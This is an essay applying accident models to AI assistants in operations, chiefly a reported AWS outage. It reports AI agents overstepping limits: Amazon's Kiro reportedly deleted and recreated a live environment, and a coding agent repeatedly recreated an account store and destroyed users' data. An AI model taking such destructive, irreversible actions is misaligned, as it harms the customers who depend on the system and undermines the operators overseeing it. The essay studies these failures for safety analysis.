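# How AI Assistants in Operations Create Latent Failure Modes

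## Latent conditions and the AI assistants now used in operations

Operations is the continuing work of keeping something running safely, such as a hospital ward, a power grid, an aircraft, a chemical plant or an around-the-clock computer service. Operators watch for signs of trouble, decide what the signs mean and act on them. They now share some of this work with AI assistants, software that uses a learned model to filter information, give advice or take actions. Examples include a tool that shows a risk score beside a patient's name, and an agent, which is a program that works toward a goal in several steps and uses other software as tools.

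An AI assistant can do its daily job well and still weaken the operation in a way that stays hidden until something else goes wrong. Safety researchers call such a weakness a latent condition, a term that comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester.

### Reason's vocabulary

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) compared five disasters of the 1980s: the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion, the King's Cross underground fire and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Each had several causes, all necessary and none sufficient alone, because such systems have elaborate defences.

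A defence is anything that stands between a hazard and a loss. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) sorts defences into engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as anaesthetists and control room operators, and procedures. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) gives a similar list and counts training and knowledge among the human defences. These are easy to overlook. For example, a nurse who knows what a normal chart looks like is a defence, but she would not appear in an inventory of the ward's safety equipment.

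An active failure occurs when someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot, signalman or nurse, makes an error or breaks a rule with an immediate bad effect. Reason had people in mind, but software that issues commands to a live system is also in direct contact with it, so a wrong command from that software is an active failure too.

In 1990, Reason used the term "latent failure" for a decision or action whose damage lies dormant, perhaps for years, until it combines with a local trigger. The trigger may be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. The people who make these decisions mostly work far from the controls, as designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff.

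Reason took his figures from the nuclear power industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983–84 and found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of them, but by Reason's count operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That 8% seems to cover only one sub-category, failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52%), which would mean that an operator's error due to lack of training counts as a training problem. Another coding would give operators a bigger share. Still, design faults and deficient procedures or documents together account for more than half of all the root causes, so most of the problems did start before the operators acted.

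*Managing the risks of organizational accidents* (Reason, 1997) gives the name "organisational accident" to a disaster with many contributing causes at several levels of an organisation. Individual accidents are more frequent, and one person is often blamed for them.

By the time of that book, Reason had also changed the term "latent failures" to "latent conditions". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of his models, traces the change to advice from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked with him. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a weakness without being an error. This distinction matters for AI assistants. A hospital that chooses an accurate assistant, tests it and trains its staff may have made a good decision that also created a latent condition, and people who look only for errors will miss it.

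Suppose a hospital pharmacy switches to a cheaper supplier, whose vials of two quite different drugs have almost identical labels. The storeroom shelves its stock alphabetically, which puts the two drugs side by side. Both decisions are sensible, and for months nothing goes wrong because the nurses read the labels. Then one night a nurse with too many patients picks up the wrong vial and injects the drug. Her injection is the active failure, the labels and shelving are latent conditions, and the habit of reading the label was the defence. Short staffing is also a latent condition. Improvement Cymru's *Reasons Swiss Cheese Model* (2023), a guide for the Welsh health service, uses a short-staffed ward and a wrong drug as its own example. Dismissing the nurse would leave the labels and shelving unchanged, so another nurse could make the same mistake.

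Reason explained to medical readers that latent conditions do harm in two ways, and an AI assistant could do harm in either way. Some conditions provoke errors in the workplace, as the vials do. Others leave a lasting gap in a defence, as when an alarm has been wrong so often that nobody trusts it.

### What an assistant takes over

Reason observed in 1990 that cheap computing power had supplied many of the defences in modern plants, and that these layers of defence had made the plants opaque to operators, who by then spent much of their time monitoring. AI assistants now take over parts of that monitoring too. It matters which parts, because a person who does a job by hand often provides a defence that is in nobody's job description.

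Assistants that filter or summarise take over reading that staff would otherwise do themselves, such as a nurse going through the notes at the start of a shift or an on-call engineer scrolling through raw alerts. Much of that effort is wasted, but someone who reads everything will occasionally notice something nobody asked about, such as a blood result that doesn't fit the diagnosis or an error message from a service that should be idle. Noticing these details by chance is a defence, and a summary can weaken it because it keeps what the model ranks as important and may omit the odd detail before anyone sees it.

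Assistants that advise take over the first judgement. A risk score gives the doctor an estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate, and a diagnostic tool gives the engineer a probable cause. When a person made that judgement, it supplied an independent opinion. If a nurse and a doctor assess a patient separately and disagree, their disagreement is a warning, but it is much less informative if one of them started from the other's answer.

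Other assistants restart the server, change the setting or send the message themselves. People doing such tasks can get distracted, which a script cannot. Larouzee and Le Coze recount that Reason's interest in error began when a howling cat distracted him while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. But a person doing the work had time between deciding and acting to notice that the command named the wrong machine, and knew afterwards what state the system was in.

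An assistant can also be a defence. A program that checks every prescription against the patient's allergies is as thorough at the end of the night as at the beginning. An assessment of any assistant should therefore cover both the defence it adds and the defence lost when it took over a task. Sales material normally tells buyers about the added defence, but nobody prepares an account of the lost one for them.

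### Where assistants are in use in late 2026

People now use the word "agent" for products on sale, trials with real patients and laboratory demonstrations, although these are different things.

In computer operations, the claims for AI assistants are large. On-call engineers respond to alerts from a company's systems, and in a serious outage an incident commander directs the response. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NeuBird AI introduced a product at Amazon's cloud conference in December 2026 that makes its agent the incident commander and brings people in when their judgement is needed. The product covers all the functions above, since it sorts the alerts, proposes the root cause and can carry out a repair. The company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, described customers who were getting millions of alerts a day when they signed on, and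 one with a 900-person chat channel just for sorting incidents. He also said that the agent can identify a security patch, build it and help roll it out within "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's own approvals, and that this used to take one very large technology company a week.

All of this is the vendor's account, given in an interview with an outlet whose video studio was a paid media partner of the conference (the outlet says sponsors have no editorial control). The interview is evidence that such a product exists and that the company has customers, but it doesn't establish how many of them let the agent command a real outage or how often its diagnosis was right. The patching claim is also unclear about approvals, since no person can review a patch in milliseconds. Either the approvals are automatic rules or the quoted time excludes them. If they are automatic, a buyer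 might wrongly suppose that human approval is still one of the defences.

Hospitals have a published record to examine, though a thin one. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, searched five databases up to September 2026 and found 28 reports that fitted their scope. They then asked whether each system really behaved as an agent, on three criteria:

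- it carried out a sequence of more than one action towards a goal;
- information that arrived along the way changed what it did next;
- depending on that information, it used an outside tool or resource, changed something in its surroundings or handed work over to someone.

Thirteen reports met all of these, eleven did not, and four were unclear. Only two of the thirteen evaluated live work between nurses and an AI system.

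The studies closest to ordinary care concern modest tasks: outpatient reception, calls to patients before a procedure, and taking the history of a patient with a balance disorder. Professionals kept the authority to decide in the patient-facing workflows. The other studies used simulations, past records or benchmarks, and the robotics studies involved no nurses or patients. Nobody had studied who answers for an error or how the patient obtains redress.

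El Arab and colleagues counted publications, so "two live evaluations" does not mean two hospitals, and they state that their figures do not estimate how common the systems are. A hospital can buy a summarising tool without writing a journal article about it. The thirteen also exclude ordinary risk scores and text generators, which agents work alongside. The review does establish how little research has examined agents in live nursing work. El Arab and colleagues also warn that, although professionals kept decision authority, having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not prove that her review was informed, timely or independent.

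For electric power, the clearest published examples come from the engineering office. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2026) describes four uses of agents in detail: running power system studies, helping to design substation lighting, drawing up bills of quantities from pricing documents, and analysing pricing strategies for battery-swapping stations. All four are working demonstrations of planning tasks. An engineer can check a lighting design the following week, but a wrong switching command from a control room operator may cut off a town before anyone checks it. Ghosh and Mittal also propose event diagnosis and congestion forecasting as promising uses for agents. These are much closer to control room work, but the four cases do not test them.

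Transport control rooms have used an older kind of automation for decades. Ground systems warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close, and route-setting software operates the signals on busy railway lines. Most of these systems use fixed rules, not learned models. They raise the same question as AI agents about the tasks that people no longer do, but their effects have had far longer to appear.

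### The claim to be tested

The central claim about all these systems is that an assistant can make ordinary errors less frequent and still add latent conditions. The general idea predates current AI. *Clumsy Use of Technology*, by Woods, Dekker and colleagues, argues that new technology creates the potential for new kinds of error and breakdown while changing the potential for old ones. It attributes these problems to how people fit technology to the needs of the work, not to the technology itself. *ACME*, a conference presentation on computer operations, states more bluntly that automation shifts some errors from operators to designers, and that the design errors are harder to detect and fix.

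An assistant can reduce errors and still increase accidents if the team's defences then miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Accidents per year are roughly the number of errors multiplied by the share that the defences miss. Suppose a team makes 1,000 errors a year and its defences miss one in every 1,000, so it has one accident a year on average. An assistant then halves the errors to 500. If the defences stay as they were, accidents halve too. But if the team now reads and checks less, and the defences miss three in every 1,000, it averages 1.5 accidents a year. Accidents rise above their original level once the defences miss more than two in every 1,000. These numbers are invented, and in a real system nobody knows precisely what share the defences miss.

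An organisation might not notice a rise in accidents. Five hundred fewer errors will show up in the first quarter's figures, but a single team would need decades of records to establish that accidents had risen from one a year to one and a half. Reason described this imbalance in 1990, writing that feedback on production is quick and clear, while feedback on safety is intermittent and often deceptive.

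The same imbalance makes the claim too easy to believe. After any accident, an investigator who digs far enough will find latent conditions, and Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason's own worry, from 1997, that the search for remote causes may have gone too far. In 1990 he had already written that if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, the idea would end up discredited, like the theory that some individuals are accident-prone. Claims about AI assistants should meet the same standard. Someone has to name the weakness beforehand and show that it exists, in the software or in the way people now work around it. It is harder to show whether the weakness then does harm often enough to outweigh the errors the assistant prevents.

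## Accident models applied to one outage

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators who use one look for the kinds of cause it describes, and it can also help people work out where to look for a weakness before it does harm. This section applies five accident models to one outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

### The outage of December 2025

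In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused the failure. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. They said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

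An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings on which a service runs. Engineers often delete and rebuild one to clear a fault. This is harmless if nobody is using the environment, but if it is live, customers lose the service.

Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, cites the newspaper's sources as saying that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them operator-level permissions. The sources also said that the engineers went ahead without a second person's approval, which the protocol usually required. A senior employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". One of these was an earlier outage that three employees linked to Amazon's Q Developer assistant, according to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

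In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the fault was a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual action. (A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to work on a system.) Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company's earlier replies to the newspaper, which also blamed user error, called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", and said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

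The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest, since both describe an engineer using Kiro with wide permissions. Amazon also says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This suggests that the earlier protocol depended on engineers choosing to follow it.

However, the account of Kiro's decision comes only from one newspaper's anonymous sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration, and it says no customer contacted it about the interruption. AWS publishes about one full post-mortem a year, according to the technology news site The Stack, so an outage of this size would not normally get one. The case is useful for comparing accident models, but it is weak evidence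 about how much harm agents do.

### Reason's layers of defence

James Reason's model is usually drawn as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, each hole is a weakness in it, and a hazard causes a loss when it passes through a hole in every slice. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, explains that Reason's 1997 book contains two versions of this picture. The fuller version adds the sources of the holes to the familiar slices, showing that latent conditions can both provoke front-line errors and weaken a defence directly. Hopkins's examples of direct weakening are the two space shuttle losses, in which the crews did nothing unsafe.

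Four defences should have stood between Kiro and the customers of Cost Explorer:

- the role, which limits the commands that will work;
- Kiro's request for authorisation before it acts;
- the engineer's own reading of what Kiro proposed;
- a second person's approval.

Amazon said the role was too broad, and the newspaper reported that nobody gave a second approval. It is not public whether the authorisation request was switched on. If it was on, the engineer presumably approved the deletion, perhaps without reading it closely, and better presentation of Kiro's plans might help. If it was off, someone had decided that Kiro could act without asking for authorisation, and locking the setting might help.

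Hopkins stresses that each failed barrier is a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without that failure. An accident can have more than one such cause, so finding a user error does not justify the conclusion "user error, not AI error". With a narrower role, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. If the newspaper's sources are right, a less destructive repair by Kiro would also have prevented the outage, even with the broad role in place.

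That broad role is a clear latent condition, and AWS could have found it in November. A team could have listed the defences against an agent deleting a live environment, then tried the command on a copy under an ordinary engineer's role. They wouldn't have needed any knowledge of AI to do this, and the test would also have led them to ask why an agent should have all the permissions of the person using it. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), from a small trade site, reports that AWS later previewed separate identities for agents, in December 2026. A separate identity would let a company give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer has.

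The barrier model explains how an existing hazard gets through the barriers, so it does little to explain why Kiro would choose deletion in the first place.

### Perrow's complexity and coupling

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory concerns two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to stop or try something else.

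Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sometimes have accidents that no amount of care would prevent. Small failures combine unexpectedly, and their effects spread before anyone understands what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, although they may be rare.

An AWS outage in October 2025 resembled his description. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* records increased error rates in a database service from late evening until 2:40 in the morning. At 5:30, connection errors began in a different service that spreads traffic across servers, and they continued into the afternoon. An engineer who saw the database recover could reasonably have thought the worst was over.

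The December outage fits Perrow's account less well. It affected one service in one region, and on the public evidence it did not spread. The senior employee's description of it as "entirely foreseeable" also counts against Perrow's account, in which accidents come from interactions that nobody could foresee. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that in much larger accidents, too, people often knew of the hazards beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons.

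Coupling is the more useful half of the theory for this outage. Deleting an environment can take far less time than rebuilding it, so a wrong command leaves little time to reconsider. An engineer who types commands one at a time can stop after the first unexpected result, but an agent that runs the whole sequence without pausing removes that opportunity, which makes the system more tightly coupled even though the servers haven't changed.

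A team could have used the theory beforehand to decide where to add slack, for instance by requiring that a deleted environment remain recoverable for a day. But the theory would not have identified which hidden interaction to fear, and it implies that each added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Nobody has published why the recovery took 13 hours. If the rebuild stalled on a dependency that the team didn't know about, complexity played a larger part than it now seems.

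### Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary

Perrow's theory concerns how a system is built. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, was more interested in how working practices change over time. In a 1997 paper on risk management, he described work as taking place within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways of working, and both pressures push practice towards the safety boundary.

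Staff do not usually notice how close they are to the boundary of safe operation. A shortcut through one defence has no visible effect while the others hold. The shortcut looks more reasonable each time it succeeds, until an ordinary variation in the work carries it over the boundary.

Amazon's engineers were under pressure to use the tools. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a paper on software engineers' dependence on AI, describes a November 2025 memo, seen by Reuters, in which two senior vice presidents made Kiro the recommended development tool and ruled out support for outside alternatives. Engadget reports a goal of 80% weekly use, with managers closely tracking adoption. Skipping a second approval and letting an agent finish the job both save effort. In Rasmussen's terms, the engineer did what the work environment encouraged, and a colleague in the same position might well have done the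 same.

But the timing makes gradual migration doubtful. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, only five months before the outage, and the memo came a few weeks before the outage. Perhaps no practice had eroded. Amazon may have given agents operators' permissions from the start, under rules written for people typing commands, in which case the team began close to the boundary. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the monthly share of production changes made without a second approval, which Amazon has not published. It is also not known whether the 80% goal influenced this engineer.

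Tracking the same figure would have been the best use of Rasmussen's model before the outage. A company can collect the figure automatically, and a rising share is a warning available before any accident happens. The figure would not have identified deletion as the dangerous command.

Someone has to choose the measure before an accident, because an investigator can find cost pressure in any business afterwards. TechTarget quotes an analyst, James Andersen, whose clients complain of "lazy engineering" by developers who are under pressure to deliver faster and give the AI too much latitude. His remark fits the model, but it is anecdotal. Studies that follow working practice over time provide better evidence on organisational drift.

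### Leveson's control loops

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem in her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In this model, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback about the result. It chooses those commands using its process model, which is its set of assumptions about the state of the process.

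Suppose a builder mounts a thermostat, a simple controller, directly above a radiator. The thermostat measures warm air, switches off the heating and leaves the room cold. Its process model is wrong because its feedback is misleading. The thermostat, boiler and radiator all work as intended, so a search for a broken part would find nothing.

A controller can make a control action unsafe by giving it when it creates a hazard, withholding it when the process needs it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for too long or too short a time. The same command to delete an environment can therefore be fine for a test environment and hazardous for a live one.

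| Element | In the December outage | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Kiro, the engineer supervising it, and the people who set access rules | Who configured the role, and why it was so broad |
| Control action | Reportedly, deleting and recreating the environment | The exact commands, and whether the engineer approved them |
| Process model | Kiro's information about the environment, and the engineer's idea of what Kiro could do | Whether Kiro had information that the environment was live |
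| Feedback | Command results, monitoring and alarms | When anyone noticed that the service was down |
| Controlled process | The environment running Cost Explorer | What state it was in, and what task Kiro had |

If the role's permissions were broader "than expected", as Amazon stated, then somebody's process model of the role was wrong. An engineer who believes that the role will block anything dangerous has good reason to supervise the agent lightly, so confidence in the permissions may have weakened the supervision. This is speculation about what this engineer believed, but a company could check for the same misunderstanding by asking engineers what their roles allow and comparing the answers with the settings.

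Before the outage, an analyst could have used STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to list every control action available to Kiro and work out when each would be hazardous. Unlike a risk calculation, STPA does not require an estimate of how often an agent will choose to delete something, a frequency nobody could have known in 2025.

A later system from Kiro's developers shows the kind of control structure that such an analysis might favour. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), the developers' account of their own product, describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team serving Kiro's users. The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts, and reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls. It posts a diagnosis with the supporting evidence, and an engineer decides what to do. In one case, at half past two on a Sunday morning,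 it reached a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. An agent with this access cannot delete the environment it is investigating, but a tired engineer may still act on a wrong diagnosis, so the design has moved some of the risk from the control action to the feedback.

STAMP has two weaknesses here. A large cloud company has an enormous number of control actions, and because STAMP assigns no probabilities, it is little help in deciding which to examine first. The idea of a process model is also harder to apply to Kiro than to a thermostat, whose design investigators can read, or an engineer, whom they can interview. Kiro's process model depends on its instructions, the files it has read and the parameters of a trained network, and the reason it prints for an action may not be what produced the action. A full log would narrow the possible explanations but not establish which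 one is correct.

### Hollnagel's ordinary variations

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, starts from days on which nothing goes wrong. The analyst divides the work into functions, which are things that people or machines do, and describes six aspects of each:

- the input that starts it;
- the output it produces;
- the preconditions that must hold first;
- the resources it uses;
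- the controls that guide it, such as a procedure;
- the time available.

Functions form a network because the output of one may be an input, a precondition or a control for another. Outputs vary from day to day. An approval may come late, or an instruction may be vague. Hollnagel argues that work usually succeeds because people constantly adjust to this variation. Occasionally, several ordinary variations reinforce one another, as small, well-timed pushes make a swing go high. He calls this "resonance", a term borrowed from physics.

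For the Cost Explorer outage, the functions would include granting access, giving Kiro a task, approving its plan, changing the environment and serving customers. Someone might grant a slightly broad role to spare an engineer repeated access requests. One person might approve the plan where two normally would. The agent might rebuild something it could have patched. Each of these variations may happen every week without harm.

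But this is largely guesswork, because a FRAM analysis depends on knowing how people normally do the work, and nobody outside Amazon knows how its engineers normally use Kiro. An analyst at AWS could have watched a few dozen routine sessions in November and compared them with the written procedure. If engineers commonly skipped the second approval, the comparison would probably have shown it.

Two other cases support Hollnagel's claim that success and failure come from the same kinds of action. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal -- No Human Required* (2026) describes an agent that runs a search database. After an 18-hour outage, it traced the fault to disks that another application had filled with old data, and cleared them. It later deleted and recreated 109 indices, the collections of searchable records, for which the database had no valid copy. The database returned to normal operation.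 (A recreated index starts out empty, so this alone does not establish that anyone recovered the old records.)

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who wanted help with passwordless login. The agent repeatedly made configuration changes that recreated the user account store or risked recreating it. The developer reported that recreating the store had destroyed existing users' data, and that a later change would have deleted the store again.

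Both agents deleted something and replaced it. The database agent removed indices that were already unusable, while the coding agent removed accounts that people still needed. A rule against deletion would have blocked the repair as well as the damage, so a useful rule has to account for what still depends on the thing being deleted.

FRAM is weakest at prediction. It has no threshold at which variations become dangerous, and a network of a few dozen functions has more combinations of variations than anyone can examine. An analyst knows which combination to draw after an accident, but has to rely on judgement beforehand, and two analysts may choose differently.

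### The dispute over the barrier model

Reason's model is the best known of the five and has attracted the most criticism. Kroll and colleagues consider it an idea that safety science has moved beyond, and describe it as one "in which failure is assumed to be random". They see safety as emergent, meaning it comes from how the parts of a system interact and cannot be found in any part alone.

This misdescribes Reason's theory, because holes left by staffing, design and management decisions are not random. Hopkins writes that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, for reasons that trace back to the organisation. He wrote his essay for a volume in Reason's honour, so it is likely to be friendly, but Reason's own texts support him on this point.

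Kroll and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticise how organisations calculate risk. They say organisations commonly multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. Picturing defences as separate slices encourages this. Suppose three checks each miss one bad change in ten. If they fail independently, one bad change in 1,000 gets past all three. If they fail together because they all rely on the same outdated document, one in ten gets through, which is a hundred times as many.

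Hopkins acknowledges this. He says the probability is tiny if the barriers are independent, but adds in a footnote that they often are not, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest. He holds that this "is not the fault of the model". That may be true, but the drawing gives its user no reason to look for such connections. This matters a great deal for AI assistants, because one tool can write a change, summarise it for the reviewer and supply the test results. The December outage may be a small example. The broad role that permitted the deletion may also have let the engineer proceed without a second approval. If so, two of the four defences depended on one setting. Amazon has not published enough to tell.

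According to Hopkins, Leveson regards the Swiss cheese model as a reinvention of the 1930s domino model, in which each event knocks over the next. He says she also criticises it for assuming a single root cause and dwelling on human error. Hopkins answers that a falling domino is enough to topple the next one, whereas a failed barrier is necessary for an accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier normally holds. He also points out that Reason traced errors back to the organisation. His answers are convincing, and Leveson's objections have little bearing on AI assistants.

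Leveson's own theory contains a stronger objection, which Kroll and colleagues repeat: accidents can occur when no component has failed. A defender of Reason could reply that such an accident reveals a missing slice, but nobody can draw a slice without knowing it is missing. Hopkins's phrase about barriers that were "supposed to be in place" covers only those that somebody had already thought of. AI agents make this gap more serious because a deletion can be a valid command, issued under valid permissions, for a reason that would be sensible elsewhere. An inspector who checks each defence against its specification may pass them all. This is a good reason to add a control analysis to the list of barriers for agents that act on live systems.

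Sidney Dekker, another safety theorist, objects that the barrier model carries over assumptions from Newton's physics, such as the idea that a large effect needs an equally large cause. Hopkins replies that light pressure on a trigger can kill someone, and that neither Newton nor Reason denies this. People who have seen one wrong setting take down a service already know that small causes can have large effects, so they don't need to settle this argument.

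Dekker's complaint about hindsight deserves more attention. Hopkins accepts that hindsight distorts judgement when investigators are assigning blame, but he is too generous in calling it a virtue when they want to prevent the next accident. He acknowledges that every accident has infinitely many but-for causes and advises investigators to concentrate on those that someone can control, which still leaves a choice. Amazon could have narrowed the role, locked Kiro's authorisation setting or made deletions reversible, and any of these might have prevented the December outage. The but-for test does not indicate which would prevent the most future outages, and hindsight leads investigators to favour the one that fits the last event.

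### Whether "user error" and "AI error" are useful categories

A verdict of "user error, not AI error" doesn't fit any of the five models or AWS's own method for reviewing incidents. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* tells engineers who identify "human error" as a root cause to ask why the error was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists it as bad practice to identify only human error and provide no training or automation that could prevent it. Amazon's public statement stops at roughly the point where this guidance tells engineers to keep investigating. The internal review may well have gone further, since mandatory peer review is a sensible response to asking why the error was possible.

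The word "user" is also ambiguous, because the person who misconfigured the role may not be the engineer who ran Kiro. If they were different people, Amazon's "user error" was a latent condition created by someone who wasn't running the tool, and the label makes it sound like a slip by the engineer who was. Amazon has not specified who made the error.

Amazon's claim that the same thing could happen by hand has a good precedent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes a 2017 outage at its main storage service. An authorised engineer, following an established playbook, entered one input of a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. The engineer's error, though, was in carrying out a sound plan, whereas Kiro's, if the newspaper's sources are right, was in the plan itself, which it carried out correctly. A limit on how many servers one command can remove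 would catch a typing mistake, but catching a bad plan requires someone to read it and understand what it would do.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This would be reassuring if the company had compared error rates for similar tasks with and without the tools, but it has published no such comparison.

An incident at Amazon's retail business in March 2026 fits the two categories even less well. In its second correction of the Financial Times, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. The engineer, the AI tool and the outdated wiki all contributed, but calling this a user error covers only the engineer's part. Amazon's remark about its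 systems is more useful because it identifies something the company can change.

Any count of AI incidents based on these labels depends on who assigned them. The OECD's incident monitor, in a machine-written entry titled *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), classifies the December event as an AI malfunction, while Amazon calls it user error. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document on the retail incidents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before the meeting for which staff had prepared the document. The deletion may have been an honest correction, since Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI tools.

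Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, objects to the word "error" altogether in *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025). Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) highlights his observation that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. If so, finding a defect after an outage does not show that it was the important one. The broad role had presumably existed for some time before December without causing harm.

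An incident record would be more useful if it stated what the AI tool did, whose permissions it used, who approved the action and what information each of them had, and left out the verdict. "AI error" could then mean only that the agent's plan was bad given the information it had. Amazon could test for this by giving the same task and information to several experienced engineers and seeing how many would delete the environment. If most would, the fault lay in the information, and a better agent might have done the same thing.

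## Checks that stop being independent

An organisation that adds an AI assistant usually keeps the person who did the work before, and counts on each to catch what the other misses. This works well as long as they miss different things. But people who work with an assistant tend to check what it flags and look less carefully at the rest, so they can begin to miss the same things it does.

### The case for an imperfect second check

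Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, defends imperfect assistants with an example from laboratory safety. An earlier study tested how well language models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories and concluded that they were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that this judges the model as if it worked alone. A researcher working late who overlooks a build-up of static electricity benefits from any second check that notices it, even one that misses many other hazards.

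Suppose the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the assistant misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the researcher is no more likely to miss a hazard that the assistant missed than any other, so both miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. Adding the assistant cuts the missed hazards from 20% to 8%, even though it misses twice as many as the researcher does. Radpour also considers a tired researcher on a night shift who misses half of all hazards. With an assistant that misses 30%, the pair misses 15%.

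Radpour expects the researcher and the assistant to miss largely different hazards because a language model doesn't tire, get tunnel vision or grow used to small deviations. That is true of the model, but both can still miss the same hazards. Some are hard for either to spot, for instance because they are rare and barely covered in textbooks. The researcher also sees the assistant's output and can be influenced by it. Radpour acknowledges that shared errors are the most dangerous, but holds that the two will mostly make separate errors when the assistant only advises or audits. Several experiments with advisory assistants contradict this.

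### Putting dependence into the sum

The share of hazards that both the assistant and the person miss is always the assistant's miss rate multiplied by the person's miss rate on the hazards the assistant missed. That second rate equals the person's usual 20% only if the two miss hazards independently.

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem when one operator checked another's work. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It includes formulas for the chance that a second task fails once the first has failed, at several levels of dependence. In the table, the person's usual miss rate, *p*, is 0.2, and the assistant again misses 40%.

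| Dependence | Person's miss rate once the assistant has missed | Value for p = 0.2 | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 20% | 8% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 24% | 9.6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 60% | 24% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40% |

Each formula can be read as describing a person who sometimes goes along with the assistant, and is then certain to miss what it missed, but otherwise checks as well as they would alone. The person goes along half the time at high dependence, one time in seven at moderate dependence, and one time in 20 at low dependence.

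At high dependence, the pair misses 24% of hazards, which is worse than the 20% that the person missed alone. Of 100 hazards, the assistant flags 60, including 12 that the person would have missed. Of the 40 it doesn't flag, the person used to catch 32 and now catches only 16. The person therefore misses 16 hazards they used to catch, four more than the assistant's flags add.

The break-even point comes when the person misses half of the hazards that the assistant missed, since half of the assistant's 40% miss rate is 20%, the same as the person's miss rate alone. To reach that point, the person would have to go along with the assistant on about three of every eight of those hazards and judge the rest independently.

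The break-even point changes with the assistant's quality. If the assistant misses 10%, the pair cannot miss more than 10% even at complete dependence, so the person who used to miss 20% is still better off. In Radpour's night-shift example, high dependence raises the joint misses from 15% to 22.5%, still less than half of what the tired researcher missed alone. Dependence is therefore most harmful when competent people trust a mediocre assistant.

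Even a good assistant can create a latent condition. If users have stopped checking its output, user and assistant together are as accurate as the assistant alone. A software update that doubled the assistant's misses would also double their combined misses, while everyone still believed that a person was checking.

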